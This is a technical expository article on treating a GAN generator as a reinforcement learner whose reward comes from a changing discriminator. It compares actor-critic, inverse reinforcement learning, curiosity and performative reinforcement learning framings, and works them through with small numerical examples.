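# The GAN generator as a reinforcement learner whose reward comes from a changing discriminator

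## The two training methods and their terms

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks with opposed training objectives. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from real data rather than from the generator. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to better separate real samples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tested it on small images of digits, faces and objects.

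A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and is trained to take well-rewarded actions more often, without being shown the correct outputs. A GAN generator fits that description at least loosely, since it receives a number for each output and no one specifies which image should go with which piece of noise. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) called this "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". Some later methods put the comparison into practice. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), which trains one language model to imitate another's answers, uses the discriminator's output as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

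### The game between generator and discriminator

Write p for the distribution of the real data, q for the distribution of the generator's samples, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimated probability that x is real. The generator is a function G applied to random noise z, so a sample is x = G(z), and q is whatever distribution results. Goodfellow and colleagues score the pair of networks with a single number, the value function of the game:

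V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real data and the second is over noise. V is the usual log-likelihood score of a two-class classifier, high when D is near 1 on real data and near 0 on generated samples. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. Only the second term depends on G, and it contains no real data, so the generator gets information about the data only through D.

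In each round, the training procedure takes k gradient steps on the discriminator, drawing a new batch of real examples and a new batch of noise for each step. It then draws fresh noise and takes one gradient step on the generator. The 2014 experiments used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. Alternating k discriminator steps with one generator step keeps the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly.

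For a fixed generator, that best value has a closed form. Each point x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and an expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The rating of a sample depends on both how often the generator produces it and how often it occurs in the data. For example, if A and B are the only possible samples and are equally common in the data, but the generator produces A 80% of the time, then D* is 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.38 for A and 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 for B. A gets the lower rating only because the generator produces it too often.

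Putting D* back into V gives

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. One computes it by taking the even mixture m = (p + q)/2 and averaging two Kullback-Leibler divergences, that of p from m and that of q from m. (The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from m is the average, under p, of log p(x)/m(x).) The JSD is zero only when p and q coincide, and in the toy case it is about 0.05. So against a discriminator that is always optimal, lowering V means bringing q closer to p, and the only minimum is q = p. There D* equals 1/2 everywhere.

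The generator's objective comes in two versions. Under the minimax loss, which follows the game as written, the generator minimises log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training the samples are poor, the discriminator rejects them with confidence, and the loss goes flat. If D is written as a logistic function of the discriminator's raw output, the logit, then the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the logit is −D, while the slope of log D is 1 − D. At D = 0.01 the two slopes have sizes 0.01 and 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest, on heuristic grounds, the non-saturating loss, under which the generator maximises log D(G(z)) instead. This loss has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient when the generator is doing badly. However, the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out that the generator's and discriminator's objectives then no longer sum to zero, so a single function V no longer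 describes the game.

Both losses become rewards with a change of sign where needed. The discriminator reward for a sample x is g(D(x)), where g is a chosen increasing function. The minimax loss gives g(D) = −log(1 − D), and the non-saturating loss gives g(D) = log D. Both functions rank samples in the same order, but the differences in reward between samples are not the same.

### Reinforcement learning

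The standard formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state s and draws an action a from its policy π(a | s), a probability distribution over actions. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state. (The value function V(D, G) of the game above is an unrelated quantity with the same name.) Q(s, a) gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, J.

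A policy also determines which situations the learner ends up in. Its occupancy measure records this as a distribution over state-action pairs, here in the normalised form that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is then the average of r(s, a) under d, divided by 1 − γ. The occupancy measure is useful for adversarial training because it represents a policy as a distribution that a discriminator can compare with another. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a discriminator to separate an expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, so the learner's occupancy measure corresponds to q in a GAN. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches its behaviour, since each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one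 policy.

Many problems have only one step. If actions earn rewards but don't affect the next state, the problem is a contextual bandit, and the state is called the context. Without a context, it is a plain bandit. The return is then a single reward, and in the plain bandit the occupancy measure is just the policy's distribution over actions. An ordinary GAN is a one-step problem because each draw of noise is a complete episode with one reward, which does not depend on the other draws. Language models are a borderline case. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. But appending a token is deterministic, and they note that if the reward arrives only for the finished text, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit with the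 prompt as context.

Most of the algorithms that matter here adjust the policy's parameters θ by following the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)] / (1 − γ)

The average is over state-action pairs from the occupancy measure. The formula raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that follows it. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, replaces Q with the observed return. In a bandit, Q is the reward itself and the divisor drops out. Two features of the formula matter when a discriminator supplies the reward. First, it contains no derivative of r, so the reward can come from anything that outputs a number, such as a program that checks an answer. Second, its derivation assumes that r does not depend on θ, so it differentiates only the policy.

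Estimates of this gradient from samples are noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a second model, the critic, to estimate the value function, while the policy, called the actor, learns from the critic's estimates. This setup somewhat resembles a GAN, and Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, construct a problem in which the discriminator acts as the critic. The usual critic changes during training because it tracks the returns of a changing policy, but the reward function stays the same.

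This last point is one of three assumptions in the standard problem. The first is that the reward function is fixed. Chen and colleagues define their basic model with rewards and transition probabilities that do not vary over time. The second is that the reward is external, meaning that the environment supplies it and the learner does not define it. The third is that the learner knows the reward function only through samples, as numbers attached to actions already taken. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the unknown environment as the core problem of the field, since with a known model and a small enough problem one could compute the best policy by dynamic programming. Theorists sometimes relax this third assumption, as Chen and colleagues do when they take the reward function as known to simplify their proofs.

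### The training loop

GAN training and reinforcement learning follow the same loop when the discriminator, rather than the environment, supplies the reward. The loop below uses GAN notation. For a policy that acts over many steps, trajectories replace single samples.

```
initialise generator parameters θ and discriminator parameters φ
repeat
    draw a batch of samples x from the generator
    draw a batch of real examples y from the data

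    update φ to raise  mean log D(y) + mean log(1 − D(x))
        # DEPARTURE: this step changes the reward function

    score each sample:  r(x) = g(D(x))

    update θ to raise the mean of r(x), holding φ fixed
        # DEPARTURE: the gradient of r may be available here

until neither network can improve against the other
        # DEPARTURE: the goal is an equilibrium, not a maximum
```

Implementations differ slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues draw new noise for the generator's step, whereas Ho and Ermon use the same trajectories for both updates. *GLARE* (2026), a method for forecasting social dynamics with language models, still alternates between fitting a discriminator to the current model's responses and training the model on the discriminator's scores.

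The discriminator update breaks the assumption that the reward is fixed and external. In the toy case with g = log D, sample B earns log 0.71 ≈ −0.34 while the generator produces it 20% of the time. If the generator switched to producing only B, the optimal discriminator would output 1/3 for B and the reward would fall to about −1.10, though B itself would be unchanged. In many reinforcement learning problems, the reward drifts for outside reasons, such as a shift in an audience's tastes. Here the policy's own change causes the drift, which makes it a case of policy-induced non-stationarity. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a music accompaniment model with the reward −log(1 − D), reports that the changing reward destabilises optimisation.

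When the generator updates, it may have more information than the standard reinforcement learning problem allows. The discriminator is a neural network, so one can compute how its output would change with each small change to the sample. For images, backpropagation carries this derivative through the discriminator and into the generator's parameters. The original GAN trains with this gradient, called a pathwise gradient. This doesn't work for text, because picking a token is a discrete choice with no derivative. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* therefore uses the policy gradient, a score-function gradient that needs only the samples' rewards and log-probabilities. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) draws the same contrast between standard GANs and Ho and Ermon's imitation method, in which the policy receives only a reward.

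The stopping condition is the least visible of the three departures. In a standard problem the goal is the policy with the highest return, and in the finite setting of Chen and colleagues some deterministic policy always attains it. In a GAN the goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of networks in which neither can do better while the other stays as it is. These goals can conflict. If one froze the discriminator of the toy case at 0.38 for A and 0.71 for B and then maximised reward, the best policy would produce B every time, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the data would rise from about 0.05 to about 0.22. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of this failure when they say that a generator trained too long without a discriminator update will map many values of z to the same x. At the equilibrium, D is 1/2 everywhere and every sample earns the same reward, so against that frozen discriminator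 the correct generator scores no better than one that always produces B. Changing the correct generator lowers its reward only once the discriminator responds to the change.

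## How the generator can be described as a policy

In Bauman's interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), Goodfellow compares the discriminator to an art critic who judges only realism. In reinforcement learning, "critic" has a narrower meaning: something that estimates the reward a policy will earn, where the reward exists independently of the estimate. A discriminator can be a critic in this sense, but it can also be the source of the reward, and the two roles are easy to confuse.

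The discriminator can be described as a critic that estimates a reward from the environment, or its output can be treated as the reward itself, with nothing further to estimate. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2020) uses the reward description when it describes the generator as getting a reward for fooling "its (constantly changing) opponent". Pfau and Vinyals worked out the critic description in detail.

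### The discriminator as a critic

In each round of the environment that Pfau and Vinyals construct, the actor submits an image by setting every pixel. The environment then shows either that image or a real one, with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the shown image is real and 0 if it is the actor's. Nothing carries over to the next round, so the problem is a stateless bandit. The critic predicts the reward from the shown image. Since a reward of 1 means the image is real, this is the discriminator's task, and the best possible critic is the optimal discriminator D*.

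A standard actor-critic method would still differ from a GAN in this environment, so Pfau and Vinyals modify it. They hide the environment's choice from the actor, because an actor that saw the real image could pass it along. They also change the critic's loss. Critics usually minimise the squared Bellman error, the squared difference between the critic's estimate and a target, which is the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state. Here there is no next state, so the target is the reward of 0 or 1, and the GAN's cross-entropy loss can replace the squared error. This doesn't change what the critic converges to, since both losses are lowest when it outputs the average reward for each image.

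The remaining changes concern the actor. In a GAN the generator follows the gradient of a classification loss, whereas an actor follows the gradient of the critic's estimate. These gradients differ by a scaling factor of 1/(1 − D) for the minimax loss and 1/D for the non-saturating loss. The actor also skips its update whenever the environment shows a real image, because it did not generate that image. It therefore updates only in rounds where the reward is zero, and learns only from the critic's estimates.

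The actor has no influence on the reward. The environment shows a real image half the time, whatever the actor draws, so an actor that outputs static has the same expected return as one that matches the data perfectly. Since J(θ) = 1/2 for every θ, the true policy gradient ∇J(θ) is always zero.

The critic's ratings nevertheless differ between images. In the toy case, they are 0.38 for sample A and 0.71 for sample B. Both are correct predictions, since 71% of the B's that the environment shows, for example, are real. But the actor's update treats this correlation as a cause. If the actor switches to producing only B, real images don't appear any more often. The critic lowers its estimate for B to 1/3 and raises its estimate for A to 1. Averaged over the images shown, its estimate is 0.5 both before and after the switch.

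Pfau and Vinyals use this to explain why the two networks become adversaries. In ordinary actor-critic learning, their objectives are complementary because a more accurate critic helps the actor get more reward. In the GAN environment, the actor has no effect on the reward, but the critic can't learn this from examples alone, so it learns features that predict reward. The actor moves towards those features, the true reward doesn't rise, and the critic then lowers its reward estimate in the direction the actor moved.

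A critic that correctly modelled what causes the reward would stop training. If it received the actor's submission in every round, including those in which the environment showed a real image instead, it would estimate an average reward of 1/2 for every submission and have no gradient to pass on. Reinforcement learning has a theory of "compatible" critics, whose form guarantees the actor an unbiased gradient, but the true gradient here is zero, so an unbiased estimate of it would not help the generator improve. Pfau and Vinyals therefore prefer to keep GANs adversarial. They hope that researchers in each field will borrow the other's techniques for stabilising training.

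### The discriminator as the reward

The zero gradient does not survive under the reward description. Here the policy is the generator's distribution q, the action is the sample x, and the noise z is the policy's source of randomness. With the discriminator held fixed, the expected return and its gradient are

J(θ) = E_q[g(D(x))]

∇J(θ) = E_q[g(D(x)) ∇ log q(x)]

where E_q is an average over the generator's samples. This gradient is zero for every policy only if all samples earn the same reward, as they do at the equilibrium. In the toy case with g = log D, moving one percentage point of probability from A to B raises the expected reward by about 0.006. The generator's update is then a genuine policy-gradient step on the reward function as it stands at that moment. So the zero is a fact about the coin toss in Pfau and Vinyals's environment, and it doesn't mean that reinforcement learning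 on discriminator scores has nothing to climb.

Here, the networks conflict because the discriminator's loss falls when it gives lower ratings to whatever the generator overproduces, and those ratings are the generator's reward. This explanation is simpler than one that depends on mistaking a correlation for a cause.

Neither description fully fits the standard reinforcement learning problem. The critic description has a fixed, external reward function, but every policy has the same expected reward, so the reward can't explain why training should end with q = p. In the reward description, the generator has an objective to maximise, but that objective changes at every discriminator update.

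A system can also have both a discriminator and a critic. Pfau and Vinyals point out that one could train the policy in Ho and Ermon's imitation method with an actor-critic algorithm. The discriminator would then supply the reward, and a separate critic would estimate the policy's expected return from that reward.

### The discriminator as a learned cost

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function, or equivalently the cost function, that would explain examples of expert behaviour. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) likens the inferred reward to a GAN's discriminator, the policy trained on that reward to the generator, and the expert's trajectories to real samples. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) show in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that the analogy becomes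 a mathematical equivalence with one particular form of discriminator.

Their starting point is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models the expert's behaviour as

p_φ(x) = exp(−c_φ(x)) / Z

x is a whole trajectory, and c_φ(x) is its cost under a function with learnable parameters φ. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−c_φ) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expert can be imperfect, since high-cost trajectories are exponentially less likely but not impossible. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means minimising E_p[c_φ(x)] + log Z, where E_p is an average over the expert's trajectories.

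The hard part is Z, because there are usually far too many trajectories to add up. Guided cost learning, an earlier algorithm by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, estimates it by importance sampling: it draws trajectories from a known distribution and divides each exp(−c_φ) by the probability of drawing that trajectory. To get useful draws, the algorithm trains a policy q to minimise

E_q[c_φ(x)] + E_q[log q(x)]

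The first term favours low-cost trajectories, and the second favours high entropy, meaning behaviour spread over many trajectories. Since q may still miss some low-cost trajectories, the algorithm mixes in the expert's trajectories and samples from m = (p + q)/2. The expert's density p is unknown, so the importance weights can use the current model p_φ in its place, giving m̃ = (p_φ + q)/2.

On the GAN side, an ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio p/(p + q). But if q(x) is computable, only p remains to be learned, and Finn and colleagues put the maximum-entropy model in its place:

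D_φ(x) = p_φ(x) / (p_φ(x) + q(x))

The logit of this discriminator is −c_φ(x) − log Z − log q(x). In practice one takes a normal classifier, subtracts log q(x) just before the final logistic function, and treats −log Z as a trainable bias. Up to a constant, the discriminator's loss is then

log Z + E_p[c_φ(x)] − E_q[log q(x)] + 2 E_m[log m̃(x)]

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

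Z = E_m[exp(−c_φ(x)) / m̃(x)]

which is exactly guided cost learning's estimate of the partition function. The gradient of the loss with respect to the cost parameters φ is

E_p[∇c_φ(x)] − E_m[exp(−c_φ(x)) ∇c_φ(x) / (Z m̃(x))]

A descent step along this gradient lowers the cost of the expert's trajectories and raises the cost of those to which the model currently assigns high probability. Guided cost learning minimises E_p[c_φ(x)] + log E_m[exp(−c_φ(x)) / m̃(x)], whose gradient is the same expression if one holds the weights m̃ constant when differentiating.

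That leaves the generator. Finn and colleagues add the minimax and non-saturating losses together, which makes the reward log D − log(1 − D), the logit itself. The expected reward is

−E_q[c_φ(x)] − E_q[log q(x)] − log Z

The generator can't affect log Z, which is part of the discriminator, so maximising this reward is the same as minimising the policy objective in guided cost learning. The two halves of the GAN's training loop therefore match those of guided cost learning.

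The match with guided cost learning is exact, but the match with maximum-likelihood fitting is exact only at the end of training. Finn and colleagues call their estimate of Z unbiased, but this is true only once p_φ equals p. Until then, m̃ is not the density of the mixture that the samples come from. In the toy case, if the current costs make exp(−c_φ) equal to 3 for A and 1 for B, the true Z is 4, but the discriminator's loss is lowest when Z is about 4.15.

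The derivation also shows why the reward changes. The reward for x is log p_φ(x) − log q(x), so it depends on q(x), the policy's own probability of producing x. In the toy case with p_φ = p, sample B has a reward of log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If the generator switches to producing only B, the reward drops to log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, even though the learned cost has not changed. The best cost function depends only on the data, and Finn and colleagues suggest that this could make training considerably more stable, but they did not test it experimentally.

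An ordinary discriminator has no such separable part. Its logit at the optimum is log p − log q, which goes to zero everywhere as the generator improves. Finn and colleagues observe that this is why Ho and Ermon's imitation method yields a policy but no recoverable cost function.

The main restriction is that q(x) must be computable. It usually isn't for an image generator that transforms noise, but it is for a language model, which assigns a probability to every token. When q(x) is computable, one could also train the generator directly by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. Finn and colleagues argue for using a discriminator because maximum likelihood forces a model with too little capacity to try to cover all of the data, so it puts probability on unrealistic samples that lie between the real ones. A generator that learns from a flexible cost function can instead concentrate on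 realistic samples, though its samples are less diverse. Their evidence comes from robotics, where inverse reinforcement learning has succeeded on behaviours that direct imitation failed to learn. This makes the argument plausible for other domains but doesn't establish it there.

Pfau and Vinyals note that their critic construction applies to all GANs but only in one special environment, whereas the connection to guided cost learning requires a special kind of GAN.

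### The generator as a curious controller

Schmidhuber (2019) argues that GANs are a special case of artificial curiosity, a method he introduced in 1990. A controller acts on an environment, and a second network, the world model, predicts what will happen. Schmidhuber (2010), a review that predates the GAN paper, describes the controller's intrinsic reward as proportional to the model's prediction errors. The controller therefore learns to produce outcomes the model can't yet predict, while the model learns to predict them. In his account, a GAN is the case where the effect of an output is defined as 1 if the output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. The controller is then the generator, and the world model is the discriminator.

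Part of this mapping is exact. Under the minimax loss, the generator's reward for a sample x is −log(1 − D(x)), which equals the discriminator's cross-entropy error on x because generated samples have the label 0. The non-saturating reward, log D(x), rises with this error but isn't equal to it. In curiosity, the reward is also a model's prediction error, and it shrinks as the model learns, so curiosity is an older example of reinforcement learning with a reward that changes in response to the policy.

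The labels fit less well. Literal membership in a set depends only on the output, but a GAN's label depends on where the output came from. In the toy case, both A and B occur in the data, so every generated sample would be a member and have the effect 1, but a GAN labels it 0. The optimal discriminator takes values between 0 and 1 because the same x can appear under both labels. The discriminator also needs real examples that no action of the generator produced. Without them, every label would be 0, and the discriminator would learn to output 0 for everything.

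The aims also differ. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that tries to provoke situations from which it expects to learn something about its environment, whereas a GAN generator's task is to reproduce a dataset. At the GAN equilibrium, the discriminator's error is log 2 per sample and can't be reduced, so a generator rewarded for what the discriminator learned, rather than for the discriminator's errors, would receive no reward there.

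The replies from the GAN side mostly concern a different method, predictability minimisation, which Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s. In this method, a predictor tries to guess the components of an encoder's code, and the encoder is trained to maximise the predictor's error. The 2014 GAN paper distinguished GANs from predictability minimisation partly on the ground that the older method was not a minimax game, which Schmidhuber disputes. Goodfellow said in 2017 that he saw no significant connection between the two methods. A 2020 article by Goodfellow and colleagues cites none of Schmidhuber's work, but its final text dates from 2018. Both the 2017 statement and the article's text therefore predate the 2019 paper and don't answer its argument about curiosity.

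In Bauman's interview, Goodfellow traces the idea to an argument with fellow students who wanted to check generated images against a long list of pixel statistics. He proposed that a second network learn which features to check. NeurIPS, where the GAN paper appeared, gave it a Test of Time award (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, 2024). These facts are relevant to who deserves credit, but not to whether the equations match. The mathematical case for curiosity is good for the generator's reward and weak for the discriminator's labels.

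### Table of correspondences

In the table, "exact" means the equations are the same under the stated condition, and "loose" means the roles are similar but the equations or aims differ.

| In a GAN | In reinforcement learning | Match | Condition or difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's distribution q | Policy | Exact | One-step problem; the noise supplies the policy's randomness |
| Generated sample | Action | Exact | Each sample is a complete episode |
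| g(D(x)) with D held fixed | Reward function | Exact | Holds until the next discriminator update |
| Discriminator | Critic that predicts reward from the image shown | Exact | In the environment of Pfau and Vinyals, with their changes to the actor-critic method |
| Discriminator | Critic that estimates the value of the actor's action | Loose | In that environment every action is worth 1/2 |
| Discriminator with q(x) built in | Cost function in guided cost learning | Exact | Needs a computable q, the logit as reward, and constant importance weights |
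| Discriminator with q(x) built in | Cost function fitted by maximum likelihood | Loose | Becomes exact once p_φ = p |
| Ordinary discriminator | Cost function inferred from an expert | Loose | Its logit mixes the data's density with the generator's |
| Minimax reward, −log(1 − D(x)) | Curiosity reward | Exact | With cross-entropy as the prediction error |
| Real-or-generated label | Effect of an action on the environment | Loose | The label records a sample's origin |
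| Equilibrium | Policy with the highest return | Loose | At equilibrium all samples earn the same reward |

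## What kind of changing reward the discriminator gives

A GAN's reward function changes with each discriminator update. Reinforcement learning has several theories of changing rewards, which differ in what they assume about the cause. The reward may drift for reasons unrelated to the learner, an adversary may choose it, or it may respond to the learner's own policy. The theories also offer different guarantees, so the guarantees that apply to a GAN depend on which assumption its discriminator satisfies.

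### A generator with two possible outputs

Suppose the data contain A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the generator produces A with probability q. The optimal discriminator then outputs 0.7/(0.7 + q) for A and 0.3/(1.3 − q) for B.

| q | D(A) | D(B) | Better-rewarded output | Average of log D over generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.375 | A | −0.760 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither | −0.693 |
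| 1 | 0.412 | 1 | B | −0.887 |

At q = 0.5 the generator produces A too rarely, so A earns more. If the generator switches to producing only A, B earns more, and D(B) rises to 1 because any B must now be real. At q = 0.7 the generator matches the data, and A and B earn the same reward. This pattern holds for every increasing function g.

How much the ratings change depends on how far the policy moves. Moving q from 0.5 to 0.51 changes each rating by less than 0.005, while moving it from 0.5 to 1 raises B's rating by 0.625.

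### Rewards that drift

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, study rewards and transition probabilities that vary over time independently of the policy. One of their applications is bidding in advertising auctions. They limit the change with a variation budget, which for rewards is

B_r = Σₜ max |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)|

where the maximum is over all states and actions. A second budget, B_p, limits the change in the transition probabilities.

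Their performance measure is dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each step's rewards and transitions, rather than with the best single policy in hindsight, as ordinary regret does. Their algorithm estimates the rewards and transitions from a sliding window of recent data, since older data may be out of date. Over T steps, its dynamic regret grows at most in proportion to (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) · T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. If the budgets B_r and B_p stay fixed as T grows, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, the budgets grow in proportion to T, so the bound does too and no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks.

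A GAN violates the independence assumption. The variation budget is supposed to describe the environment, but in a GAN it depends largely on the generator's own updates. The generator can therefore reduce the drift by taking smaller steps, which wouldn't work if the drift came from outside.

### Rewards chosen by an adversary

*Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) drops the limit on how much the reward can change and lets an adversary choose a new reward function at every step. But it assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed and known, and that the learner sees the whole reward function after each step, including the rewards of actions it didn't take.

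No algorithm can guarantee a high total reward under these conditions, so the goal is low regret against the best fixed policy. Even-Dar and colleagues run a separate copy of an "experts" algorithm in each state. Each copy shifts probability towards actions whose Q values have been high so far. For any sequence of reward functions, the average regret per step over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The bound depends on the number of actions and on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, but not on the number of states.

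When the reward responds to the policy, regret doesn't measure what the generator could have gained. Suppose the generator stays at q = 0.5 for many rounds and receives D itself as the reward. It earns 0.479 per sample on average. Always producing A would have earned 0.583 on the same reward functions, so the regret is 0.104 per round. But a generator that had actually produced only A would have faced a different discriminator and earned 0.412. The regret still correctly indicates that A was too rare.

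*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that most no-regret algorithms for this setting assume an oblivious adversary, one that can't adapt to the learner's past actions. A discriminator adapts, because it trains on the generator's samples. In a one-step problem where the learner sees every reward, the standard experts bounds still hold, even if the rewards react to the learner's policy.

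On the other hand, the optimal discriminator is more constrained than the worst-case adversary in the theory. That adversary could reward A and B in any pattern, whereas the data and the generator determine the discriminator's ratings. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) argues that when losses change adversarially, it is unrealistic to expect any fixed policy to perform well throughout. In a GAN, however, a generator that matches the data is a fixed policy that does perform well. When the discriminator is optimal for some other generator, the matching generator gets a higher average reward than the other one. If the other generator has q = 0.5, the matching generator would average 0.521 and the other 0.479.

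### Rewards that respond to the policy

The closest match is performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) introduced in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Here, deploying a policy π produces a Markov decision process M(π), whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on π. Mandal and colleagues distinguish this from drifting and adversarial rewards because the environment responds to the policy instead of changing arbitrarily. Their examples include recommender systems that change how people use a platform. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a leader-follower game, in which the followers adjust whenever the leader changes policy.

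A GAN fits this model exactly if its discriminator reaches its optimum after every generator update, with the generator as leader and the discriminator as follower. There are no state transitions, and the reward for x is g(p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))). The reward depends on the policy through q(x), and changes in the policy are the only source of non-stationarity.

When the reward depends on the policy, "the best policy" can mean two things. A performatively optimal policy gets the highest reward after the environment has responded to it. A performatively stable policy is a best response to the environment it produces, so retraining in that environment can't improve it. Mandal and colleagues show that the two can differ with an example that has one state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and b gives 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive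 number. Always taking b is stable and gives an average reward of 1/2 per step. Taking a with probability 1/4 raises the average to 1/2 + ε/8, but isn't stable, because b then has a higher reward than a.

In the two-output GAN, the only stable policy is q = 0.7, because at any other value the generator could gain by shifting towards the higher-rated output. This policy is also performatively optimal, since the average of log D peaks at q = 0.7. Both results also hold with −log(1 − D) in place of log D, and for any finite set of outputs. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier work for accepting stable policies that are suboptimal, but that objection doesn't apply to this idealised GAN.

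Training may not reach the stable policy. Mandal and colleagues analyse repeated retraining, in which the learner fully optimises against the current environment, deploys the resulting policy and starts again. In the GAN example, plain retraining would jump between all A and all B. They therefore assume that the reward changes by at most ε_r times the change in occupancy measure, and make a similar assumption about transitions. They also subtract a penalty from the objective, equal to λ/2 times the squared size of the occupancy measure. If λ is large enough relative to ε_r and the matching constant for transitions, retraining converges quickly to a policy that is stable for the penalised objective.

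The required penalty can be very large. In the two-output example with D as the reward, ε_r is about 2.4 and the theorem requires λ above about 57. The penalty favours even distributions, so at λ = 57 the stable generator produces A 50.2% of the time instead of 70% and has learned almost nothing. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a smaller penalty may also work.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, removes the sensitivity assumption by looking for a stable mixture of policies instead of a single stable policy. The learner keeps the policies from all T rounds and draws one at random for each episode. The mixture is stable if no fixed policy would have earned more on average in the environments that those policies produced. The learner uses Hedge, an experts algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of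 its value and then renormalises. If transitions don't respond to the policy, the mixture approaches stability at a rate of 1/√T, even if the reward changes abruptly with the policy. If transitions do respond, the bound on the mixture's distance from stability no longer shrinks to zero. Adversarial imitation is the first case, because the discriminator changes the rewards but not the dynamics of the world in which the learner acts.

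For a one-step problem with n possible outputs and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible gain from switching to a fixed policy is at most √(ln n / 2T). This has a direct consequence for an idealised GAN with D as the reward. Against the discriminator that is optimal for q, a generator that matches the data earns more than q by

½ Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

where q(x) is again the generator's probability of producing x. This advantage is zero only when q = p. A stable mixture must therefore consist mostly of generators close to the data. With two outputs and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.006, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 percentage points in the frequency of A. The result requires an optimal discriminator in every round. Hedge also stores a separate probability for every possible output, which is impossible for images.

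In practice, the discriminator doesn't reach its optimum after each update, so the reward also depends on earlier generators and on the discriminator's own training. Even if the generator were frozen, its reward would keep changing until the discriminator reached its optimum. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) attribute the changing reward in adversarial imitation to both the changing policy and the learning dynamics of the networks. They also point out that, unlike a reward from an unknown environment, the learned reward is internal to the algorithm, so the practitioner can inspect it anywhere and limit how sharply it varies.

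### The gradient that ignores the discriminator's response

Each generator update holds D fixed, whether it uses a pathwise or a score-function gradient. But the optimal D depends on q, so a complete derivative would also include how D changes with q.

For the minimax loss, the part of the derivative that is missing when D is held fixed is zero. Let V*(q) be the highest value of the game that any discriminator can achieve against q. By the chain rule, its derivative is the direct effect of q on V plus the effect of q on D times the effect of D on V. The optimal discriminator maximizes V, so a small change in D has no first-order effect on V and the second term is zero. This is the envelope theorem, also known in this form as Danskin's theorem. In the two-output example at q = 0.5, the derivative with D fixed is log(1 − 0.583) − log(1 − 0.375) ≈ −0.405, and the total derivative of V* is also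 −0.405. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, show that the two derivatives also match for a broad family of divergences, including the Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler divergences.

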